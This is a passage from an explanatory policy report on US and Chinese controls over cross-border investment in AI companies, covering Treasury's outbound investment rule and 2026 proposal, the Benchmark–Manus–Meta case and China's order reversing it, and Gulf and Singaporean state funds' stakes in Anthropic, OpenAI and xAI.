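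| Government lists | A notifiable deal becomes banned if the company is on certain lists | Adds the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies and a biotechnology list |
| Americans who run foreign companies | Must not knowingly direct banned deals | Must also report notifiable deals that they knowingly direct |

A flat ban is simpler to apply, since investors no longer have to find out how a company trained its models. It also removes the small influence that the thresholds gave American investors over what a developer built. A Chinese company can currently take American money if it keeps its training runs under 10²⁵ operations. Under the proposal, it would gain nothing by staying below that limit, and a cautious company with one small model would face the same ban as a reckless one with a huge model.

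The new test of control would cover companies that have moved abroad. For example, a Singapore AI company that is 40% Chinese-owned does not meet the 50% test, but it would count under the proposal if its founder were a Chinese citizen who could direct its management under a shareholders' agreement. Treasury would also look at where a company does most of its business, regardless of its stated headquarters. Rhodium Group links this change to Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that moved to Singapore and took money from an American venture firm.

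American start-ups also have a reason to keep track of these definitions. If more companies count as covered foreign persons, investors will probably ask for the NVCA's optional covenant on the subject more often and check it more carefully.

The government lists would mainly affect the companies that supply AI developers, because the proposal already bans investment in all the developers themselves. For instance, an investment in a maker of mature chips might only need a notification, but it would be banned if the company or one of its affiliates was on the Pentagon's list. The proposal also bans investment in makers of high-bandwidth memory and some optical parts for AI data centres.

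At present, an American partner at a foreign fund need only stay out of banned deals. Under the proposal, the partner would also have to personally report any notifiable deal they had directed. Rhodium Group expects this to complicate how such people recuse themselves from decisions, and says that companies may come to see Americans as liabilities. A foreign fund could respond by giving its Chinese deals to colleagues of other nationalities, without losing any deals.

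### Limited partners and small deals under the proposal

The $2 million limit and the contractual assurance remain available for now. *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says that the current programme stays in force while Treasury finishes the new rules, which would not apply retroactively. The future of the limit and the assurance is less certain, because although Treasury intends to carry over some definitions and concepts from the 2025 rule where they fit the Act, Latham & Watkins notes that the Act signals changes to the excepted transactions.

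An endowment negotiating with a ten-year fund should therefore not rely on the exact terms of today's exception. Because the sample side letter includes the words "as amended or replaced", the manager's promise changes with the law and could become far more burdensome. A fund that can now back a small Chinese chatbot company without breaking its promise would then have to leave the endowment's money out of that deal too. Chinese technology funds would find few promising start-ups that do not develop some kind of AI system, and their managers might prefer to raise the money from investors outside the United States.

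Wiseman and Tang report that the new rule "would only apply to investments that exceed $50,000". Read literally, this would allow a $40,000 stake in a Chinese developer that would otherwise be banned. But their account does not distinguish banned deals from those that only require notification, so it is a weak basis for assuming that small banned deals would be legal. Either way, the threshold would barely affect large developers' funding, because $50,000 covers almost none of the cost of training a modern model.

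Treasury is taking comments on the proposal until 7 December 2026 and could still change any part of it. Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official now at the law firm King & Spalding, called the proposal "just the first step in a fairly long process".

### Enforcement

Treasury's first penalty under the outbound investment rules was a $200,000 fine for Amidi, the parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play. On 19 April 2025, a Chinese fund that Amidi controlled invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. Amidi did not notify Treasury, which found the deal through its own market monitoring. *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026) reproduces much of the department's announcement of 7 October 2026. Treasury had issued the penalty in July, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces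 First Enforcement Penalty* (2026).

The fine was more than twice the investment. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty was $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever was greater. Twice the value of Amidi's deal was about $185,000, so the maximum was $377,700, and Treasury charged a little over half of that. For a $100 million deal, the maximum would have been $200 million. Deliberate violations can also lead to criminal prosecution, and Treasury can force an investor to sell a stake bought in a banned deal.

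These powers were stronger than those of an investor with a safety covenant. Unlike an investor who sues for damages, Treasury did not have to prove a loss or even show that the deal had harmed national security.

But the penalty did not affect Noematrix. Amidi's offence was failing to file a form, and the investment itself was legal. The proposal would ban such an investment, because the new definition covers robots that run on an AI model. Treasury could then try to make an investor such as Amidi sell its stake, but the company might just get a different shareholder.

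In the programme's first 21 months, Treasury received about 100 notifications of semiconductor and AI deals from venture firms, asset managers, banks and individuals. It was also monitoring possible violations, including unreported investments. Treasury published one fine in that time, which does not show that nearly everyone complied. It relies on its own monitoring, on tips, and on investors who report themselves. The *Outbound Investment Security Program Enforcement Overview and Guidance* encourages investors to do so promptly and completely.

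### Did the money stop, or come from somewhere else?

American venture investment in China fell from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, before the rule existed, according to figures from the data company PitchBook that Reuters reported in August 2023. These figures cover all industries, not just AI. China's crackdown on its technology companies and higher American interest rates could explain much of the drop. Investors also knew that Washington was discussing controls, and some may have left early, so simply comparing the years before and after January 2025 would miss part of the rule's effect.

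Treasury's count of notifications is also hard to interpret. At the average rate in CSET's data, Americans would have joined about 100 Chinese AI deals in 21 months, the same as the number of notifications Treasury received. The match is probably a coincidence, and not evidence that nothing changed, because the two counts measure different things. Treasury's includes chip companies and leaves out both banned deals and AI deals below the thresholds. CSET counted only AI companies, regardless of what their models could do.

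There is more concrete evidence that funding moved. Sequoia Capital announced in June 2023, two months before Biden's order, that its Chinese arm would become an independent firm. That firm, HongShan, later invested in Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. The same Chinese team could therefore keep backing AI developers without an American parent. HongShan's American limited partners must still follow the outbound rule when they commit new money, but the firm can raise funds elsewhere.

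Other developers raised money from state-backed investors. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi state oil company Aramco, was joining a round of about $400 million in Zhipu. In March 2025, two months after the US added Zhipu to the Entity List, investors including funds owned by the city of Hangzhou put more than 1 billion yuan (about $137 million) into the company. Zhipu may still have raised less than it would have with American help, and some of these investors might have invested anyway, but the company kept growing and then listed successfully.

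DeepSeek barely needed outside investors because High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund it grew out of, paid for its research. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips and had never been money. He had little reason to exaggerate the damage from chip controls and might have preferred to play it down. If he was right, the chip shortage slowed DeepSeek, but a complete ban on American investment would have done little to slow it.

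Less is known about smaller companies. A start-up without a rich parent company or support from a city government may depend more on a venture firm's contacts, and failed start-ups attract less attention than successful ones. The cases of Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek therefore probably make the rule look weaker than it was. A fairer test would compare young AI companies in China with similar companies in technologies the rule does not cover, before and after 2023, and would include those that closed.

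Based on current evidence, the rule has most likely reduced American ownership of private Chinese developers without leaving the strongest ones short of money. Developers would find it harder to replace American investors if more governments had similar rules, and Rhodium Group expects the United States to press its trading partners to adopt them. Until they do, American restrictions mainly give more bargaining power to the city governments and Gulf funds that can still invest.

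## Manus: American venture money, a Chinese-founded company and two governments

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out whole tasks for its users, such as browsing the internet and writing reports. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, started in China, took money from an American venture firm, moved to Singapore and sold itself to Meta, the American owner of Facebook. The US Treasury questioned the venture investment, and the Chinese government made Meta give up the company. Butterfly Effect builds on other companies' models instead of training large ones of its own, which matters a great deal under the American rule but hardly at all under the Chinese one.

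### From Beijing to Singapore

Xiao Hong, who had already founded a software company in Wuhan, started Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in April 2022. Its engineers developed the early version of Manus, according to Chambers' *Offshore shell, onshore roots*, a Chinese disputes lawyer's analysis of the case, and Xiao still held 28% of the company in early 2025. The group added a Singapore company around 2023, long before the team moved there.

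Manus launched in March 2025, and Chinese state media celebrated it as the country's next DeepSeek. Within weeks Benchmark, a Silicon Valley firm and early backer of eBay and Uber, led a $75 million funding round and put one of its partners on the board. The press reported a valuation of about $500 million, which the company never confirmed.

On 9 May 2025, Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* reported that Treasury had asked Benchmark whether the new outbound investment rule covered the deal and, if not, why not. Other American venture capitalists had already publicly attacked the investment.

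The company moved its headquarters to Singapore that July and laid off staff in China. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million.

China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes Manus's move as a way around American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms. Benchmark had already invested, so the move could only have helped with later investments. Rhodium Group says Treasury's review came after the move, but Semafor reported the review about two months before it. The order matters because the American rule depends on what an investor knew, or should have known, when it made the deal.

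### Meta buys the company and has to sell it

Manus announced on 29 December 2025 that it was joining Meta. The parties did not disclose a price. Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) put it at around $2 billion, and other reports went as high as $2.5 billion. Meta completed the purchase without waiting for any Chinese approval and, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*, began building Manus's technology into its chatbots.

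On 8 January 2026, China's commerce ministry spokesman, He Yadong, said the ministry would investigate whether the purchase complied with Chinese law, according to Reuters' *China to assess, investigate Meta's acquisition of AI startup Manus*. In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, summoned Xiao and his co-founder Ji Yichao to Beijing. Officials then barred the two men, who lived in Singapore, from leaving China, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The Wall Street Journal described this as guidance and not a formal ban, and the commerce ministry said it knew nothing about it.

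On 27 April the NDRC's review office prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to reverse it. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to stop using the product, and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion towards buying the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*).

Some of Manus's former investors bought the company back from Meta for $2 billion in August. Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) names the technology company Tencent and the venture firms ZhenFund and HSG (also called HongShan). Benchmark, the largest shareholder before the sale to Meta, did not take part. Tencent took over Benchmark's former stake and became the largest shareholder. In September, TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that Manus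 was operating independently again under its founders.

If Benchmark kept Meta's payment, it probably left with a large profit. At the reported prices, the $75 million round bought about 15% of the company, a stake worth about $300 million at a $2 billion valuation. A Chinese company replaced Benchmark, the American investor whose involvement had worried Washington.

### Benchmark's investment under the 2025 rule

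Benchmark, an American firm, bought shares in Butterfly Effect, a private company, after the rule took effect in January 2025. The rule therefore applied if Butterfly Effect was a covered foreign person, which depended on its ties to China and on what it did with AI.

Benchmark's lawyers, from several large American firms, argued that Butterfly Effect was not really Chinese. Its parent company was incorporated in the Cayman Islands, its staff worked in the United States, Singapore, Japan and China, and it kept its data on Western companies' servers outside China.

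The Cayman incorporation does not settle whether Manus's parent was a Chinese company, because under the Treasury Department's *Person of a country of concern*, a company also counts as one if it has its headquarters or principal place of business in China. The company moved its headquarters out of China only after Benchmark invested. Even if the parent did not count as Chinese under that test, it could still be a covered foreign person if most of its spending went through a Chinese business that did listed AI work. Engineers in Beijing had developed the product.

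The rule's 50% ownership test is another problem for the lawyers' argument. The Benchmark round accounted for about 15% of the company, so most of it still belonged to founders, staff and earlier investors, several of them Chinese. A Chinese citizen living in Singapore still counts as a Chinese person unless they are also an American citizen or permanent resident. The full list of shareholders is not public, but Butterfly Effect could easily have met the test both before and after it moved to Singapore.

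The lawyers had a better argument about the technology. They called Manus a "wrapper", a product built around models that Anthropic, the Chinese company Alibaba and possibly others had trained. When the Treasury Department (2024) published the rule, it defined an AI system to include any application that runs partly on a model, so Manus clearly was one. But it said that a company using someone else's model *develops* an AI system only if it does something like redesigning or substantively modifying that model, so sending requests to Anthropic's Claude would not count.

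Butterfly Effect also fine-tuned some of the models, meaning it trained them further for its own purposes. Treasury exempts fine-tuning strictly for a company's internal, non-commercial use, but Manus was a commercial product. Fine-tuning outside the exemption is still not automatically a "substantive modification". Treasury gave only one example of such a modification, removing a model's safeguards, and a light adjustment to make a model better at planning tasks might not qualify.

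If the fine-tuning did qualify, Benchmark would almost certainly have had to notify Treasury. The rule adds up all the computing power behind a system, including the original training of a model that someone else built. Suppose Butterfly Effect had fine-tuned a model with 30 billion parameters that its maker had trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took about

6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion = 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations

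which is 27 times the level for notification and about a quarter of the level for a ban. With that much data, even a model with 1.2 billion parameters would pass the notification level. A ban would have required a much larger model or a military, intelligence or surveillance use, and nothing public suggests that Manus had one.

Most likely, the investment was legal but Benchmark should have reported it, provided that the fine-tuning was substantial. Benchmark had 30 days after closing to report it. The press first reported the round on 25 April, so the deadline may not have passed when Treasury's letter arrived, and Benchmark could have filed as a precaution. The rule protects investors who inquire diligently and still do not learn an important fact, but it gives less protection to an investor who knew the facts and received bad advice about what they meant.

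Treasury has announced no finding against Benchmark, and its first penalty under the programme went to another investor, Amidi.

The case also shows a weakness in using training computation to identify important AI companies. Ji wrote in April 2025 that the agent had shown "emergent capabilities". Semafor pointed out that much recent progress had come from running models repeatedly until they reached a good answer, rather than from training larger ones. A company that improved AI this way could stay below every threshold.

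### The same facts under the 2026 proposal

Treasury's October 2026 proposal would make the wrapper argument much harder, because its flat ban on AI investment expressly covers agent software. Benchmark's lawyers could still argue that Butterfly Effect did not "develop" the models, but only if Treasury keeps its 2024 explanation of that word. Showing that the fine-tuned models were small would not help them.

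The proposal's two new tests of whether a company is Chinese are where it does most of its business and whether a Chinese person can direct its management through shares, a contract "or otherwise".

| Test | April 2025, when Benchmark invested | December 2025, after the move |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 rule: company based in China | Probably met | Not met |
| 2025 rule: at least half Chinese-owned | Probably met | Possibly met |
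| 2025 rule: developed a covered AI system | Met if the fine-tuning was substantial | The same |
| Proposal: a Chinese person can direct management | Probably met | Probably met until Meta took over |
| Proposal: main business in China | Probably met | Not met |
| Proposal: develops any AI system | Very likely met | Very likely met |

Under the proposal, Benchmark's investment would therefore probably have been illegal, and Butterfly Effect could not have solved the problem by relocating first. It is unclear how far "or otherwise" extends. A founder with a large stake and a contractual right to choose directors can clearly direct a company, but a chief executive who runs it from day to day and can be dismissed by the board may not have that kind of power. If Treasury counts such executives, a Singapore company owned entirely by Europeans could lose access to American money by hiring a Chinese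 citizen to lead it.

Meta's purchase fit more easily within the American rules. The 2025 rule exempts an investor who buys out every Chinese owner, as long as the company is no longer a covered foreign person afterwards. Gordon (2026), in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, noted that Meta planned to end the company's operations in China. In Washington's view, a complete sale to an American company removed the Chinese connection, which was what Beijing objected to.

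### The powers China used

China blocked the sale under its Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, which took effect in January 2021. The NDRC and the commerce ministry jointly lead the reviews. Foreign investors must file before they take control of a business in certain sensitive fields, including important internet services and "key technologies" (Zhou, 2026, *The Meta-Manus deal*). If they do not file, the authorities can call in the deal for review.

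A review has up to three stages of 15, 30 and 60 business days, and officials can extend the last in special circumstances. They can then clear the deal, clear it with conditions or prohibit it. They can also reverse a deal that has already closed, and the parties cannot appeal. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) calls the Manus acquisition the first completed deal that China had ordered undone under the Measures.

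The order was a single sentence and did not explain why an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one counted as foreign investment in China. Chambers suggests a plausible reason based on China's Foreign Investment Law, which covers investment in China that a foreigner makes "directly or indirectly". Because people in China had developed Manus, the authorities could treat Meta as indirectly buying a Chinese business that had mostly moved abroad.

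O'Melveny and Chambers both find support for this in the order's reference to the Manus "project" instead of a named company. That evidence is thin, because *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), the English version from the state news agency Xinhua, refers to "the Manus acquisition project", where "project" could mean the deal.

The commerce ministry had also listed laws on export controls, technology trade, outbound investment, data transfers and mergers. No authority has announced that the sale broke any of them. O'Melveny points out that the rules on technology exports and data cannot reverse a change of ownership. Competition law can reverse one, but the regulator would have needed evidence of harm to competition and would have had to publish its reasons.

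The technology export rules were also a poor fit. At the time of the order, China's list of restricted technologies covered AI interfaces only if they were designed specifically for Chinese or the languages of China's minorities, and Manus sold mainly to users abroad.

Chinese lawyers have suggested several motives for the order. Zhou, who practises in Beijing, thinks the government feared losing agent technology, data and skilled engineers to an American rival, and that it saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to escape its rules. Chambers adds that the order is a warning to other founders not to build a company with China's cheap engineers and electricity and sell it to an American giant. Both explanations fit the timing, but the government has confirmed neither.

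It is also unclear why Meta complied so fully. China could not directly cancel share transfers between foreign companies, but it could act against the two founders, and Chinese investors were ready to buy.

The order could not restore everything. Manus told users on 11 August that it would delete some data created since 29 December, and gave those affected until 23 August to save copies. By then Meta's engineers had had months to study how the agent worked, and deleting data would not remove what they had learned.

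The United States had used similar reasoning against TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In 2020 it ordered ByteDance to give up TikTok's American business, almost three years after ByteDance had bought the company that the business grew from. ByteDance's parent, like Butterfly Effect's, was a Cayman company with its main operations in China. But Congress published its reasons for the 2024 law that forced a sale, the Supreme Court reviewed that law, and ByteDance eventually kept 19.9% of a new joint venture, whereas Meta got no published reasons or appeal and kept no stake.

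### China's newer controls

China has since added controls on earlier steps in the route Butterfly Effect took. China Money Network reports that new rules on overseas investment took effect on 1 June 2026. They let the authorities review investments and transfers abroad on national security grounds. They also cover services such as sending technical experts overseas or training foreigners, which companies may not use to pass on restricted technology. Under these rules, officials could have examined the move to Singapore when it happened instead of waiting for a sale.

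The NDRC also said in April 2026 that it would look much more closely at foreign investment in Chinese AI companies, particularly from the United States. The statement described how officials would use their powers and was not a published ban. Around the same time, China's securities regulator became stricter about "red chip" structures, in which an offshore company owns a Chinese business and sells shares to foreigners. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) treats this tightening and the order against Meta's purchase as a possible turning point for foreign investors.

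On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

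| Chinese measure | Status in December 2026 | Step in the Manus case that it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Security review of foreign investment | In force since January 2021 | Meta's purchase |
| Rules on overseas investment, technology and staff | In force since June 2026 | The move to Singapore |
| Closer review of foreign money in AI companies | Announced in April 2026 | Benchmark's investment |
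| Stricter treatment of red chip structures | Under way | The Cayman parent |
| Export controls on 23 AI technologies | Draft, with advance registration required | The transfer of the agent's technology |

Under the draft, a company like Butterfly Effect could stay in Beijing and sell its agent worldwide over the internet, but it might need a licence to move the underlying technology to Singapore. The draft would therefore hinder the company's departure much more than exports of its product.

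### What a company can avoid by moving

A company that moves can change its place of incorporation, its headquarters, where its staff work and where it stores data. The 2025 American rule depends mostly on these factors. The 2026 proposal and China's security review depend much more on where the company first developed its technology and on its founders' Chinese citizenship, which stay the same when the company moves. Founders can change nationality, but the process is slow.

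The two governments also want opposite outcomes. A Chinese-founded company can satisfy the United States by passing completely into American ownership, but China may forbid that. If the company stays under Chinese control to satisfy China, the proposal would shut out American investors. In June, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) relayed a report that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. Incorporating there would make Manus Chinese under even the simplest American test and undo whatever it had gained by moving.

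Founders who start their company and develop its technology abroad give China a much weaker claim to that technology, although the American test of control could still apply to them. They can also raise money from investors outside both China and the United States. A buyer can make Chinese clearance a condition of closing, as Chambers advises, or approach the NDRC voluntarily. If Meta had done so, it would have risked losing the deal, but not having to take apart a company it had already absorbed.

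China's definition of control makes it harder for foreign investors to ask for safety conditions. A foreign investor with less than half the shares can still have control if it can materially influence the company's business decisions, staff, finances or technology. A veto over the release of a dangerous model might well count. An American fund that asked a Chinese developer for this veto could make even a small investment subject to a security review, just as a foreign fund that asks an American developer for the same right can come under CFIUS's jurisdiction.

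### Safety in the two governments' decisions

Neither government is known to have asked whether Manus was safe to use. The US Treasury asked whether Benchmark had to report its investment. China's order gave no reasons, and the laws the commerce ministry listed concern trade, data and ownership. An agent that acts on the internet by itself could leak private information or do damage by mistake, but neither government is reported to have required an outside test of Manus or a limit on what it could do.

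The American rule bears on safety in one small way. It counts removing a model's safeguards as developing an AI system, so a Chinese company that strips them from someone else's model is more likely to fall under the rule than one that leaves them in place. The proposed flat ban could remove that distinction.

China had a better opportunity to set a safety condition. Under the Measures, it could have approved the sale with conditions that the foreign investor had to accept in writing. Such conditions have to remove a threat to national security, and officials could have counted an agent that is easy to misuse as a threat. They prohibited the sale instead, and no safety condition on the buy-back has become public.

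## Gulf and other foreign money in American AI developers

The US Treasury questioned an American firm's investment in Manus because of Manus's ties to China. Investment also flows into the United States, where foreign governments own stakes in the leading AI developers through funds in Abu Dhabi, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. Their money could undercut American investors who ask for safety conditions, because a developer that dislikes the conditions can raise money abroad instead. A foreign government might also use its stake to win concessions from the developer.

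### Anthropic's change of position

After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, its administrators sold its Anthropic shares to repay customers. Several sovereign wealth funds were interested in the shares. Anthropic ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds, according to a March 2024 CNBC report cited in PYMNTS's *FTX’s Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors*.

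Abu Dhabi, the richest of the United Arab Emirates, was allowed to buy. Data Center Dynamics reported that about two dozen investors agreed to pay $880 million for two-thirds of FTX's stake. The biggest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment Company, a fund owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, which paid $500 million. FTX had originally bought 8% of Anthropic, so ATIC's purchase came to roughly

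(500 ÷ 880) × ⅔ × 8% ≈ 3%

of the company, or somewhat less because later funding rounds had diluted FTX's stake. None of the $500 million went to Anthropic, since FTX was the seller, and the shares had carried no votes while FTX owned them.

In July 2025 Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff, in a message that WIRED obtained, that the company would seek new investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) quotes his main reason, that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and that staying at the frontier of AI would be "substantially harder" without it.

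Amodei also pointed to Anthropic's competitors. An Emirati state investment group was backing OpenAI's $500 billion data centre project, announced that January. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had joined President Trump on a tour of the Gulf in May, but Anthropic had not. Amodei called this a "race to the bottom" in which companies gained an advantage by getting closer to Gulf governments. He argued that because the developers had no common policy, Anthropic would be at a disadvantage if it alone refused the money.

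Amodei wanted the investments to be "purely financial" and to give the investors no leverage over Anthropic. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports that he admitted the money would "enrich dictators". He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for a business to follow.

State funds soon became regular investors. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) joined Anthropic's $13 billion Series F round later in 2025, EnterpriseAM reported, and Singapore's GIC made what GIC (2026) calls a "significant investment" in the same round. GIC and the American firm Coatue led the $30 billion Series G in February 2026, and Abu Dhabi's AI fund, MGX, was among the co-leads, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026). Anthropic named GIC as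 a co-lead of the $65 billion Series H that May, and MGX and Temasek, a second Singaporean state investor, as significant investors. QIA also took part, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

### The critics' reply

Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* treated Amodei's message as a sign that even developers who had promised to be ethical were giving up their principles to pay for infrastructure. In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) accused the company of a double standard. Anthropic had published a policy paper in May 2026 arguing that democracies had to stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. The paper focused on China and did not mention that Abu Dhabi, which Biddle calls a repressive monarchy, owned part of Anthropic.

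The charge of inconsistency is hard to answer. Anthropic excluded Saudi Arabia in 2024 for security reasons but let Abu Dhabi become a shareholder in the same sale, though neither is a democracy. Amodei's best defence is that owning shares is different from controlling the technology, since a state that owns 1% of Anthropic can profit from its models without having any say over them. WIRED reported that he still opposed building large training clusters in the Middle East, because an authoritarian government could use them to gain military power.

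His argument about competitors is weaker. Every developer can say that its rivals will take the money if it refuses, so the argument would justify all of them in taking it. Anthropic's acceptance of Gulf money also did not keep it from less careful companies, at least in MGX's case, because MGX also invested in OpenAI and xAI, Musk's AI developer.

### Who owns what

Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) lists the Gulf investors in the three developers. The table adds the Singaporean funds and ATIC. A dash means that neither Semafor nor the reports of Anthropic's funding rounds mention a stake.

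| Investor | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATIC (Abu Dhabi) | Paid $500 million for FTX shares in 2024 | – | – |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Co-led Series G, joined Series H | Shareholder | Shareholder |
| QIA (Qatar) | Joined Series F and Series H | – | Shareholder |
| GIC (Singapore) | Joined Series F, led Series G with Coatue, co-led Series H | – | – |
| Temasek (Singapore) | Joined Series H | – | – |
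| HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | – | – | Shareholder |

HUMAIN is an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. xAI is now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which listed its shares in June 2026.

Little is public about the investors' rights. None of these funds had a board seat of its own at Anthropic before the listing, and none can choose a director there or at OpenAI now. Confidential side agreements could still give a fund an observer seat or regular reports.

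MGX is the most politically connected of these investors. Abu Dhabi conceived the fund in 2023, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Its founding shareholders were the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, so it is hard to see MGX as a purely financial investor.

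The investment has been profitable so far, as *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) shows without relying on an exact stake. Before the Series G closed, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. If MGX invested $500 million at the $380 billion valuation, it would have bought 0.13% of Anthropic, which the Series H and the listing would have diluted to about 0.11%. At the listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, reported in The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026), that stake would have been worth about $1.7 billion, more than three times what MGX paid nine months earlier. Like other investors with large gains, MGX has little reason to press for a pause.

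### Can foreign money replace investors who set conditions?

A state fund can weaken a safety condition without investing anything, because its offer improves the developer's best alternative. Suppose a group of American funds offers a developer $10 billion at a pre-money valuation of $350 billion and asks for an outside test before each release. The best offer without a condition comes from another American investor, at $300 billion. The owners would sell

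10 ÷ 360 = 2.78% with the condition, or 10 ÷ 310 = 3.23% without it.

If the company is worth $350 billion after the investment, the difference is worth about $1.6 billion to the owners, so they would accept a condition that cost them less than that. If a state fund then offers $10 billion at $340 billion and doesn't require a test, the owners would sell it 2.86%, and the difference would shrink to about $280 million. The American funds would lose more than four-fifths of their bargaining power, even if the developer used the foreign offer only to negotiate.

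It is unclear whether any developer has rejected an American investor's safety terms and taken Gulf money instead. Neither Kurko nor Semafor describes such a case. American investors in the largest rounds may not have set any safety terms, since none have become public. Amodei's message is indirect evidence that foreign money mattered, because he thought Anthropic would struggle to keep up without it. But he was comparing Gulf money with a shortage of money, not with American money that came with conditions.

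By the end of 2026 Anthropic hardly needed Gulf investors, since its stock market listing had raised more money than MGX hopes to manage in total. Even if American and Gulf funds agreed to ask Anthropic for a safety condition, they could not force it to accept, because it could raise money from other stock market investors instead.

OpenAI, which had trouble filling its late 2026 round, is in a weaker position. A state fund willing to fill the gap would have made it easier for OpenAI to refuse other investors' terms, but the fund would also have been well placed to ask for its own.

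### Influence without votes

Amodei wrote that the hope of more money in future rounds could give Gulf investors "some soft power" and make their other requests harder to refuse. He worried that Anthropic might have to agree to some of those requests to get the largest possible investments. An investor can gain this kind of influence without a vote or a veto, because the developer can guess what would please it.

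A Gulf state might ask for a data centre on its territory, early access to a new model, or help in building its own AI industry, any of which could increase risk. A data centre abroad puts a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, within reach of a foreign security service. A government with early access might use a model before the developer has finished testing it.

State funds could use the same influence for safety. GIC was in the best position to try, because it led or co-led two Anthropic rounds. Like a large pension fund, it also has investments across the economy that an AI accident could damage. No safety condition from GIC has become public. CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) suggests that GIC will have more chances to raise safety.

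MGX's stakes in three competing developers could help or harm safety. If Anthropic takes customers from OpenAI, an investor in only one of them gains or loses, but MGX's gain on one stake partly offsets its loss on the other. MGX therefore has less reason than an ordinary shareholder to want any one of them to race ahead, and might accept an industry-wide pause more readily. But if all three sent it confidential reports, it could learn which was furthest ahead and press the others to catch up. There is no public evidence that MGX has done either.

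Neither Kurko nor Semafor reports a decision at a developer that a Gulf investor changed. This is only weak evidence that Gulf investors have no influence, because soft power would be hard to detect. A developer that quietly drops a criticism of a government or moves a data centre up its list of projects can always give a commercial reason. Anthropic's listing should reduce the risk, since investors have less to offer a company that doesn't need their money. It cannot eliminate the risk, because governments can also be large customers and suppliers of electricity and land.

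### When CFIUS can review a small stake

CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, can examine any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American business. A 2018 law also lets it examine some minority stakes in businesses that work with critical technology or critical infrastructure, or that hold sensitive personal data about Americans. A leading AI developer probably qualifies in at least one of these ways, for example because users tell its chatbot about their health and finances.

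Under the CFIUS regulations, a minority stake in such a business comes within the committee's reach if it gives the foreign investor any of the following, however few shares it buys:

- a seat on the board, an observer seat, or the right to nominate someone to either;
- access to important technical information that is not public;
- involvement in substantive decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting its shares.

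The committee has 45 days for a first review and usually another 45 for an investigation. The president then has 15 days to decide. The committee can approve a deal, agree security terms with the parties, or recommend that the president block it. It can also review a deal the parties never reported, including one that has already closed.

The US government has used these powers to block Gulf investment in AI. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that the government had made Prosperity7, the Saudi fund that later backed Zhipu, sell its shares in Rain AI, a Californian start-up designing AI chips. Sam Altman of OpenAI was an early investor in Rain.

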